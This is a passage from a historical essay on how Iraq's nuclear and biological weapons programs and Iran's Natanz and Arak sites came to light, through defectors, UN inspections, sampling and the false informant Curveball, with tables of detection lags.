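The biggest omission was Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometers north of Baghdad, where Iraq was installing calutrons on an industrial scale. The site was far more conspicuous than the small, nearly invisible centrifuge plant that worries specialists. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. Its substation could supply 175 megawatts, nearly 600 times what 10,000 centrifuges would need. Iraq was building a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, in the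 north.

American targeting files already listed both places, but nobody had connected them with nuclear work. The power cables ran underground, and Tarmiya had no air defenses and few of the fences that analysts expect around a secret plant. Inspectors learned only later that the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders.

The air force discovered Tarmiya's importance more or less by chance. Early in the war, a pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out, which convinced planners that the site was important. Bombers destroyed Tarmiya and its twin, but analysts still thought Tarmiya might be making centrifuges or missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), the Pentagon admitted that another nuclear site, Furat, was never attacked because analysts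 took it for an ordinary industrial plant.

### The defector and the convoy

The ceasefire required Iraq to declare all its weapons of mass destruction and gave UN inspectors the right to go anywhere. In the weeks before they arrived, Iraq moved equipment, demolished some buildings and bulldozed rubble into others. The first nuclear inspection team, in May 1991, ruled out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya but was not sure what the main building had been for.

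While that team was in the country, an Iraqi engineer drove up to a US military checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991). He told the Americans that he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project and that the bombing had missed some nuclear facilities. His name did not become public at the time.

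Over the following weeks, American surveillance detected large round objects, possibly magnet parts, that Iraqi crews kept burying, digging up and moving near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. More than 20 were seen on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carried boxes under tarpaulins. On June 23 inspectors tried to enter a military base where some of this cargo had gone. Guards kept them out for three days, and the base was empty when they got in.

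Until then the Iraqis had always had at least six hours' notice of an inspection. On June 28 the team arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Fallujah. Guards again refused to open the gate but let some inspectors climb a water tower just inside the fence. From there they saw about 100 trucks start up and leave by the back. Their colleagues drove 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq later invited the team to inspect a substitute convoy, which carried none of the items in the photographs.

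The pictures showed that Iraq was hiding a major program and breaking the terms of the ceasefire. Under heavy UN pressure, Iraq admitted to its enrichment work in July and then helped inspectors recover equipment from the desert.

### What the laboratories found

Inspectors had meanwhile been wiping dust off equipment and walls and collecting soil, plants and water. The first eight inspections in 1991 produced 464 such samples, the Office of Technology Assessment reports. Some contained uranium with nearly all of its uranium-235 removed, whereas the waste from an ordinary enrichment plant still contains about 0.3 percent. Only electromagnetic or laser separation could have removed so much, and nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of the West in laser technology, so the samples pointed to electromagnetic separation.

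The samples could thus identify the method without anyone's testimony, although the experts were slow to accept the answer. Some samples also gave false readings, apparently because a scientist from a US national laboratory had carried particles from his own workplace into several Iraqi sites. But by the end of the third inspection, the samples and other evidence were strong enough that Iraq could no longer keep up its cover stories.

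An undeclared enrichment program was itself a violation, so the inspectors in Iraq, unlike the visitors to the Soviet laboratories, did not have to prove what the work was for.

### The records in Baghdad

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. Inspectors knew that the program, cover-named Petrochemical-3, kept moving its records to stay ahead of them, and nearly every site they had visited had no documents. On September 23 Kay's team of 45 entered a design center in Baghdad at dawn and found reports on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear core. The next morning they found purchasing and personnel records in another building, across the street from hotels where inspection teams had been staying for months.

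The inspectors walked out with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes. Iraqi forces held them in the parking lot for four days, while the inspectors read documents over the phone to headquarters. Iraq eventually let them keep copies, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna. The papers gave inspectors conclusive proof that Iraq was trying to build a bomb, and Iraq then admitted it.

An insider helped with this discovery too. A senior Pentagon official told The New York Times that a recent defector had pointed the team to the building and even the room. Davis and Kay say only that the target "had been known for some time". The Pentagon official said at least three Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the nuclear program had fled since the war ended.

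### What the first defector added

Before the engineer spoke, the Americans had seen the plant at Tarmiya and watched people empty it, but they couldn't explain what they saw. He told them that Iraq was using calutrons and that the project was enormous, which gave them a reason to pay attention to large round pieces of metal on trucks. Images had shown where equipment was and would soon show where it was going, but not what it was for. Samples could reveal how uranium had been enriched, but were less useful for judging the size of the project or finding equipment that had already been moved.

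Davis and Kay wrote that his testimony made the puzzle "much easier to piece together", which seems about right. Inspectors with unlimited access, dust samples and a ruined building full of transformers would probably have reached the same answer without him, perhaps within months. But by then Iraq might have hidden or destroyed much more of the equipment.

He probably would not have come forward without Iraq's defeat. He escaped through a US checkpoint on Iraqi soil, which existed only because of the war. About 27,000 people had worked on the program for up to ten years, but no insider is publicly known to have exposed the calutrons before the bombing. Then at least three left within seven months. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, also defected after the war, in 1995.

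Not everyone in the program came forward after Iraq's defeat. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the secret uranium enrichment program, buried evidence of it in his garden in 1991 and kept quiet until American troops took Baghdad in 2003, according to NTI's *The Man with Iraq's Bomb in his Garden*. A foreign agency may have had an unacknowledged source inside the program, but if so, his information did not reach the people choosing targets.

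### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In June 1991, just after the first defection, US experts still thought Iraq had been at least five years from a bomb. In mid-July, after the calutrons had become public knowledge, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people expected Iraq would have tested one before the end of that year. That September Ahmed Hashim, a physicist and consultant on Iraq's military, told The New York Times that Iraq might have exploded one by 1993 or 1994. Davis and Kay's article put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* says the program was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

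The state of Tarmiya supports the longer estimates. Its main hall had room for 70 separators, which at full performance would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, only eight were running, none at full performance, and workers were assembling 17 more. Iraq had been installing about one a month, and at that rate the other 62 would have taken five years. According to Iraq, Tarmiya had produced little more than half a kilogram of uranium, enriched to an average of 3 or 4 percent. The smaller machines for the final stage of enrichment had never been tested.

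Iraq had a possible shortcut to a bomb in the highly enriched uranium in Tuwaitha's declared reactor fuel. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a plan to divert this uranium to a weapon by April 1991. The US Air Force put the amount Iraq held at just over 25 pounds, about a third of what a bomb needed. The Los Angeles Times reported that inspectors had found about 98 pounds. The higher figure probably included fuel already used in a reactor, which would have needed chemical processing before it could be used in a bomb. Before the war, US analysts had thought that a crash program might produce one crude device in less than a year.

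Even with enough uranium, Iraq would still have lacked a working weapon design. An October 1991 inspection report concluded that, if Iraq's own account was true, it had not yet developed a practical implosion weapon, and its engineers seemed to be having trouble with the detonator electronics. It therefore seems unlikely that Iraq could have built a bomb before the end of 1991. It could plausibly have taken two or three years if the calutron work had sped up, and five or more if it had not.

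### How long detection took

The detection lag here is counted from June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak. Counting from 1982, when electromagnetic separation experiments began at Tuwaitha, would shorten each figure by about a year.

| Stage | Event | Years from June 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| First tip, early reading | Centrifuge purchases in Europe, by mid-1988 | About 7 |
| First tip, late reading | The engineer's defection, May 1991 | About 10 |
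| Confirmation of enrichment | Convoy photographs, samples and Iraq's admission, June and July 1991 | About 10 |
| Public disclosure | News reports of the defector and then of the calutrons, June and July 1991 | About 10 |
| Confirmation of weapons work | Documents seized in Baghdad, September 1991 | Just over 10 |

The purchases were arguably the first tip, because they convinced Western governments that Iraq was planning a secret enrichment plant. But they pointed to centrifuges and led nobody to Tarmiya. The first tip about the electromagnetic program, on which Iraq had spent most of its effort, arguably came from the engineer. Laboratories may have found suspicious uranium on the hostages' clothes in late 1990, about half a year before he came forward, but if so, nobody seems to have realized that it came from calutrons.

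## Iraq's biological weapons and the false informants before the 2003 war

By the end of 1991 Iraq had admitted to enriching uranium and trying to design a bomb, but it hid its biological weapons program for almost four more years. UN inspectors then confronted Iraq with evidence from its own imports, which led it to admit that it had made germs for weapons. People often credit the exposure to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's secret weapons programs for long periods, but he fled to Jordan in August 1995, five weeks after the admission.

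Iraq first set up an institute for biological weapons work in 1974, but it achieved little and closed within five years. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by the last UN inspectorate in Iraq, dates the restart to 1983, when the defense minister approved biological research alongside work on chemical weapons. UNMOVIC considered this the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons programs. The research group was small, with 10 people at the end of 1985 and about 18 a few years later, a tiny fraction of the nuclear program's workforce. In 1989 a new plant at Al Hakam began producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that paralyzes the muscles.

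Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, so it was not yet a full member when it made these weapons. Its clearest violation was failing to declare them after the 1991 ceasefire.

Before the Gulf War, US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was developing anthrax and botulinum toxin at several sites and might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents, according to the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate US intelligence failures. Iraq later declared about 30,000 liters. Between 1991 and 1995, some human sources reported that the agencies had underestimated the quantities and missed some sites. The commission did not identify these sources or explain why the agencies first suspected the program, so the first tip may have come from an insider.

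### Seventeen missing tons

In 1991 the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq told UNSCOM that ten people at a site called Salman Pak had studied three bacteria for defensive purposes, written ten papers and stopped in 1990.

By 1994 the inspectors had discovered a secretive government purchasing office that seemed to be supplying a possible germ factory. That December they asked several governments for information about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel gave them documents on 10 tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, from the British company Oxoid. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998) reported this, citing a New York Times investigation. It is unclear how Israel got the documents. If someone at a supplier leaked them,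 that person would count as an insider here only if they had access to the weapons program itself.

Hospitals also use growth medium to identify the bacteria making a patient ill. UNSCOM therefore had to show that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use, and it set out its figures in an April report to the United Nations (1995). The purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988. Inspectors had found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so they could have used at most 1.4 tons in the seven years since the purchase. At that rate, the missing medium would have lasted them 85 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

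Iraq's figures for hospital use were vague and kept changing, but this hardly mattered. To account for the missing 17 tons, hospitals would have had to use about twelve times as much as Iraq claimed.

Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq did not buy the types that hospitals use most, and the types it did buy were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Iraqi officials called the order a one-time mistake, but inspectors learned of more purchases in 1989 and 1990.

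Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, no drums had gone to any region without riots, and no one had tried to replace the losses, although tons of the same medium remained in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents and then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, an UNSCOM inspector, later gave slightly higher totals of 42 tons imported and 20 missing, as summarized in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.

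UNSCOM could not tell from the subtraction what had happened to the medium, and concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of it to make biological weapons. Other evidence supported this suspicion. Iraq said that Al Hakam had always been an animal feed plant, but its animal house had expensive filters of the kind that keep germs from escaping. Iraq had also bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles small enough to spread efficiently as a weapon. A foreign supplier confirmed that the purchasing office had tried to order especially dangerous strains of anthrax.

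Iraq's leaders were discussing the biological file well before Kamel left. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records that in February 1995 they considered how Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, might interpret it. They badly wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, and in late May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Ekeus that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if that looked likely.

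On July 1 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, though it denied putting them into weapons. The news was public by July 11, while Kamel was still in Baghdad. That day, *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995) reported that the admission had set back Iraq's hopes of selling oil again.

### What Hussein Kamel added

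Iraq kept lying about the weapons themselves. In late July a UNSCOM team reviewed a draft of Iraq's new declaration and found that its omissions seemed designed to hide either filled weapons or the military's role. The team strongly advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq submitted it on August 4. The next day Aziz warned that cooperation would end unless the Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions by August 31.

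The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the sequence that followed. Kamel left Baghdad on August 7 and reached Amman the next day. On August 13 an Iraqi minister invited Ekeus back, claiming that the government had just learned that Kamel had been hiding information from the inspectors. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline. On August 17 Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. (It later put the number of bombs at 157.)

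On August 20 Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had still not given him a single document. Soon afterwards the minister asked him to stop at a farm, supposedly Kamel's, on his way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found boxes holding well over half a million pages. Most were about nuclear work, but many covered biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

Ekeus interviewed Kamel in Amman on August 22, five days after Iraq had admitted to the filled weapons. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows Kamel largely confirming what Ekeus put to him. When Ekeus said that Iraq had filled bombs in December 1990, Kamel agreed and said where. He said there had been "very few" missile warheads, and said yes when Ekeus suggested 25. He also described how the work had moved between sites and named some of the people in charge.

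Kamel called the story about his farm a joke. He had an obvious reason to deny hiding the documents, but Iraq's later account makes it unlikely that he alone was responsible. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites to pack up their important papers and give them to the security services.

Kamel told the inspectors little about biological weapons that Iraq had not just admitted. His departure had a greater effect, because within ten days a government that had been threatening to end cooperation abandoned its latest declaration and replaced it with a much fuller one. Iraqi officials presumably expected him to talk and wanted to give their own version first. He may also have told Jordanian or Western officials more than the public record shows.

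UNSCOM claimed that it had "detected and identified" the program. That is fair for production, but UNSCOM had only suspected that Iraq had filled weapons, and nothing suggests that Iraq would have admitted this in August if Kamel had stayed in Iraq. Türk and van Walsum (1999), the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN, circulated a later UNSCOM report with their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. In that report, UNSCOM divided its whole record into the periods before and after Kamel's departure and acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the first.

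### "Nothing remained"

Kamel also told Ekeus and his inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents and that "nothing remained", but governments largely disregarded this. He was inconsistent about whether the destruction happened before or after inspections began, but he credited the inspectors with an important effect.

He seems to have been right. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991, and probably its remaining bulk agent too. Inspections had been more intrusive than Saddam expected, and he had ordered Kamel to get rid of the stocks. Iraq kept the Al Hakam plant until 1996, when UNSCOM supervised its destruction.

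British officials took a different lesson from Kamel. Tim Dowse, a former head of Britain's intelligence assessments staff, told the Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation of the war, that Kamel had exposed a campaign of deception "directed from the top". He said this had shaped Britain's approach from then on. Dowse also recalled some doubt about whether Kamel could have known that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons, though Kamel was better placed to know about the biological ones.

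The 17 tons of missing growth medium remained on lists of concerns, including one in a briefing for the UK Parliament, long after Iraq had admitted growing germs in it. In early 1995 the gap was strong evidence of a weapons program because Iraq could not offer a believable peaceful use for the medium. By the end of that year Iraq was known to have made weapons, and the question was whether any were left. Missing records couldn't answer this, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and would have lacked proper records of that too. UNSCOM's suspicion was reasonable, since it had some physical evidence that Iraq had kept a few biological warheads beyond July 1991, when it claimed to have destroyed them, but this evidence fell far short of showing that Iraq had a stockpile in 2002.

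### How long detection took

The detection lag here is counted from 1983, when Iraq restarted the program. Counting from 1974 would add nine years.

| Stage | Event | Years from 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| First tip | Intelligence of unknown origin, before January 1991 | At most 8 |
| Confirmation of production | Growth-medium accounting and Iraq's admission, April to July 1995 | About 12 |
| Public disclosure | UNSCOM's April report and news of the admission in July 1995 | About 12 |
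| Confirmation of filled weapons | Iraq's admission after Kamel left, August 1995 | About 12 |

No insider is known to have directly supplied any of these. Kamel deserves partial credit for the last, although Iraq made that admission before inspectors had spoken to him.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and no UN weapons inspectors returned until November 2002. In early 2000, US agencies began receiving reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom they code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq had begun moving its germ production into mobile units in 1995 to evade inspectors, and that one unit had been working since 1997. He also claimed that an accident during a production run in 1998 had killed 12 workers, and that he had been present.

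The informant's story was plausible, and it explained why nobody had found a factory. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program for years, UNSCOM had found Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation", and American contractors who copied the design he described found that it worked.

The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that Germany's intelligence service controlled the informant Curveball and passed his claims to the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The DIA distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them. The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to check who he was or what he could have known. It saw itself as a conduit and left that job to analysts, who could judge whether his reports were technically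 sensible but not whether he was honest.

An American official met Curveball once, in May 2000, to look for medical evidence of the accident, but the results were inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none, and that he seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and for a time could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of people who make things up.

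Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. They also took UNSCOM's years of fruitless searching to mean that Iraq had hidden the trailers well. The WMD Commission noted that the analysts seemed never to have considered that there might be nothing to find. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 and did not want to do so again.

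In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. Curveball's reports were the main reason for the change, though the estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The three other informants on the laboratories had provided one report each.

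At about the same time, a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. In December one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. Curveball's reports had improved when he needed help settling in Germany and tailed off after he got the right to stay. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and partly corroborated. The subordinate correctly objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a location, not what went on there, but the analyst prevailed.

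On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the mobile laboratories in a speech to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. Nobody had told him that Curveball's account was in doubt. The division chief later said he had warned CIA director George Tenet and deputy director John McLaughlin shortly before the speech, but neither remembered a warning. The commission could not establish exactly where communication failed, but it found that serious concerns about Curveball were widely known at the CIA by then.

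Curveball's story was false, and it seems to have become more alarming as it was passed on. German officials later said that the Americans had exaggerated his claims and ignored warnings about him. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five of them said he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do it. Their account is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident. But a British review led by Lord Butler also found a problem in how his information had been passed on. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the review concluded that an accurate version would not have supported the British judgment that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agents.

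In the spring of 2003 American-led forces found two trailers in Iraq, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen and found no evidence of mobile germ laboratories. The supposed designers had never heard of Curveball. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the alleged accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had invented the story to get asylum.

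### Other informants before the war

One of the three supposedly corroborating informants had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report. Nothing linked the two documents, so analysts had to remember the notice, and two months later they began using his claim again. The claim went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings held to check the speech but did not realize that the claim came from this informant.

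Although the group's informants became notorious, the commission found that they had a "negligible" effect on the overall US assessments. It also reported that CIA investigators had found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball.

Britain had its own unreliable sources. Butler's review found that checks after the war had cast doubt on "a high proportion" of Britain's human sources and their reports, according to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament. The Iraq Inquiry describes one case in which British intelligence tracked down the man who had supposedly supplied two reports, and he denied doing so. If he was telling the truth, someone between him and London had invented them. Two other British sources were still considered reliable after the war, and their reports had been less worrying than the rest.

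According to a briefing by the think tank BASIC (2018), Butler found that Britain had not relied too heavily on exiles, while a US Senate committee criticized faulty intelligence from defectors.

### Exposing programs and telling the truth

Curveball does not count as an insider under the definition used here, because he could not have had access to a program that didn't exist. But the agencies that received his reports couldn't know this. He had relevant training, had worked for the Iraqi government, and described secret work in detail, much as a genuine insider would.

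A list of real secret programs excludes false informants like him by design. It can show how often insiders exposed programs that existed, but not how often people who claim to be insiders are telling the truth, which depends heavily on how common secret programs are.

If 5 countries out of 100 have a secret program and a genuine insider comes forward in 3 of them, insiders expose 60 percent of the programs. If someone also comes forward with a false story in 1 in 20 of the other 95 countries, there are about 5 false informants, and only 3 of the 8 informants are telling the truth. If 50 of the 100 countries had programs, the same rates would produce 30 genuine insiders and only 2 or 3 false informants.

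These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Governments do not publish lists of the informants they turned away, and the false informants who became famous did so because they helped to start a war. The numbers also depend on whether one counts informants or reports, since Curveball alone accounted for almost 100 false reports.

Curveball wanted asylum, as did two earlier informants whose information was largely accurate: the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who asked for it in 1989, and the engineer who told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons in 1991. Outsiders soon visited the places those two men had described, but nobody could check Curveball's story that way during the almost three years in which it became the main evidence that Iraq was making biological weapons.

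## Iran's hidden nuclear sites: exiles, intelligence agencies and stolen files

On August 14, 2002, an exile group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran told reporters in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, one near Natanz and the other near Arak. Both sites existed, but the reporters had reason to be wary of the source. The council was the political wing of the MEK, an armed movement based in Iraq that wanted to overthrow Iran's government, and the United States considered it a terrorist organization. That same summer, US analysts were relying on false stories about Iraqi germ laboratories, one of which had come from an informant supplied by Iraqi exiles.

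Iran had been an NPT member since 1970. Hassan Rouhani, its chief nuclear negotiator from 2003 and later its president, gave fellow officials a frank history of the program in a speech published as *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005). He said the effort to make nuclear fuel began in the late 1980s. Iran first tried to buy the technology openly, mostly from the Soviet Union and China. When they refused, it turned to the black market, including the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. Around 1999 the government gave its atomic energy organization more money and exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. One listener complained that the work should have been done in secret. Rouhani replied that this had been the intention, but "the spies exposed it."

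### What the exiles got right and wrong

The council's spokesman gave unusually specific details about the Natanz site in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002). He placed it beside a named village on an old highway, 25 miles southeast of Kashan. He said two construction companies had started work there two years earlier, under the pretense of a project to fight the spread of the desert. He named a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave its Tehran street address and its director's name. He also described a quarrel with the local governor's office, where officials were angry that nobody would tell them what the project was.

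He correctly identified the Arak site as a heavy water project. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors use it to slow down neutrons. These reactors can run on natural uranium and are good at producing plutonium, so a heavy water plant suggests a possible second route to a bomb.

Jafarzadeh did not say that Natanz was for enriching uranium. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the council called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. That would normally mean a factory for turning uranium into reactor fuel, which is much less worrying than an enrichment plant. Jafarzadeh also claimed that Iran would be able to test a bomb within several years and that it led the region in producing biological weapons. Iran has still not tested a bomb, and no public evidence supports the claim about biological weapons.

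### Who knew first

In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs published a rival account in the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel*. He reported that US analysts had suspected both sites for about a year and had high-resolution satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before his article, and so before the press conference, the United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates, and a handful of the agency's staff had started studying commercial satellite photographs.

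Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, quoted Hibbs's report at length in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He argued that the Americans had watched Iran dig two enormous holes and told the IAEA, and that someone then leaked the story to the exiles, who got the details wrong. He also thought an informant in the Khan network might explain how the United States knew about Iran's interest in centrifuges. He made the case again a year later in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007), after a former US intelligence chief had credited Iranian opponents of the regime.

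Several American officials supported this version. CIA director George Tenet said in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet, 2004) that it was "flat wrong" to think the opposition's reports had surprised his agency. According to Bellona, Secretary of State Colin Powell had told an interviewer in March 2003 that the IAEA was learning about Iran's program from information that intelligence had made available. But both men had an interest in defending the agencies, and Tenet was speaking during the scandal over Iraq's missing weapons. President George W. Bush could have claimed the discovery for his own government, but he said in March 2005 that a dissident group had pointed the sites out to the world.

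Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, is a better witness because he had no stake in the CIA's reputation. According to the Associated Press's *UN atomic experts invited to inspect two nuclear facilities* (2002), he said in December that he had learned of Iran's expansion of its nuclear facilities six months earlier, around June and two months before the exiles spoke. Reuters, however, reported that the agency had not known of the sites in August. ElBaradei did not name Natanz, but his remark matches Hibbs's report so closely that the American account is probably right, and the exiles made the public disclosure without having given the first tip.

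Their announcement still mattered, because governments had kept what they knew to themselves. The State Department declined to comment on the day of the press conference. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, ElBaradei raised the two sites with the head of Iran's atomic energy organization in September 2002, citing the press coverage. Rouhani also described the agency's questions as a reaction to the uproar in the media.

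### Where the exiles got their information

The exiles said their information came from sources inside the Iranian government. If that is true, the public disclosure originated with insiders, though the first tip may not have.

Many people believe that Israel gave the exiles the information. Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar wrote in a book on the program that very senior Israeli intelligence officials had told them Israel knew of Natanz a year before the press conference, according to Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop*. ElBaradei told the journalist Seymour Hersh that he had been informed that the material came from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, as Hersh reported in *Our Men In Iran?* Another book, which Middle East Eye's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'* criticizes, says the CIA suspected that both the Mossad and British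 intelligence were using the exiles as a mouthpiece. None of this is firsthand, and Israeli officials may enjoy the credit. But the accounts agree, and Israel had a plausible motive, since a leak through exiles would pressure Iran without exposing Israel's own sources.

This would not rule out an insider. The officials told Melman and Javedanfar that Israel had kept quiet because it was concerned for its sources' safety, which suggests that the sources were people. A satellite couldn't have picked up the quarrel with the governor's office, the cover story about the desert or the name of Kala-Electric's director. Whether the exiles or a foreign service got the information first, somebody inside Iran talked or somebody intercepted a conversation. The mistake about the purpose of Natanz might mean that the source was a builder or a local official who knew the site but not what would go into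 it, or that an intelligence service gave the exiles only part of what it knew.

Rouhani gave the most detailed account from the Iranian side in a 2004 speech, which Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006) quotes. He said the exiles had gone to the area, taken photographs and got information from some people by telephone. He did not say whether those people knew who they were talking to. He added that one or two employees of the atomic energy organization were spies for other countries and had photographed the site from the time digging began. Satellites also played a part.

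If the official was right about the employees, they were recruited agents and count as insiders, and their photographs could have come before the American suspicions. He was speaking to officials who wanted to know why the secret had got out, and blaming spies was easier than admitting that the excavation was visible from orbit. But he also blamed satellites, and he had access to Iran's own investigations. The first tip about Natanz may well have come from an insider, but the only public evidence for this is his remark.

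### The photographs and the first visit

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the exiles' directions to find the sites and bought commercial satellite photographs, which CNN (2002) dated to September. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002), published on December 12, the institute identified the Arak site as a heavy water plant because it resembled others. It corrected the exiles about Natanz, concluding from the shape of the buildings and from other sources it did not identify that the site was most likely a centrifuge plant.

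Iran had not clearly broken the rules by building either site. Albright and Hinderstein noted that its safeguards agreement required it to let inspectors into a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived. Other countries had agreed to provide design information much earlier, but Iran had not. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* reported that Iran told the IAEA in September 2002 that it was building new facilities for making nuclear fuel. Iran then postponed the inspectors' visit from December to February. An Iranian government spokesman denied that Natanz was underground, although the State Department said satellite images showed workers covering parts of it with earth.

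President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a televised speech on February 9, 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. ElBaradei arrived later that month. One official in Vienna had worried that he would find empty buildings and have nothing to say to the world. Instead, the visitors were "taken aback" by how advanced the plant was, a State Department official said. Satellites had shown where the plant was, but apparently not how far the machines inside had progressed. A pilot plant already held more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003), and the main halls were meant to hold over 50,000.

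The exiles' later tips were less useful. In late 2004 ElBaradei reported that inspectors had visited three locations at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, that public reports had linked to enrichment. They saw no such work there, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. According to Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel*, an IAEA official said in April 2005 that none of the group's reports since the first had led to conclusive evidence. Kerr pointed out that inspectors were at least able to check those reports.

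### Dust in a watch factory

One of the exiles' leads was probably better than that official acknowledged. In August 2002 they had named a company, Kala-Electric, usually spelled Kalaye Electric. Baragona (2003) reported that in February 2003 they described an enrichment project near Ab-Ali, outside Tehran, that was registered as a watch factory. They probably meant that company's workshop, where Iran had developed its centrifuges.

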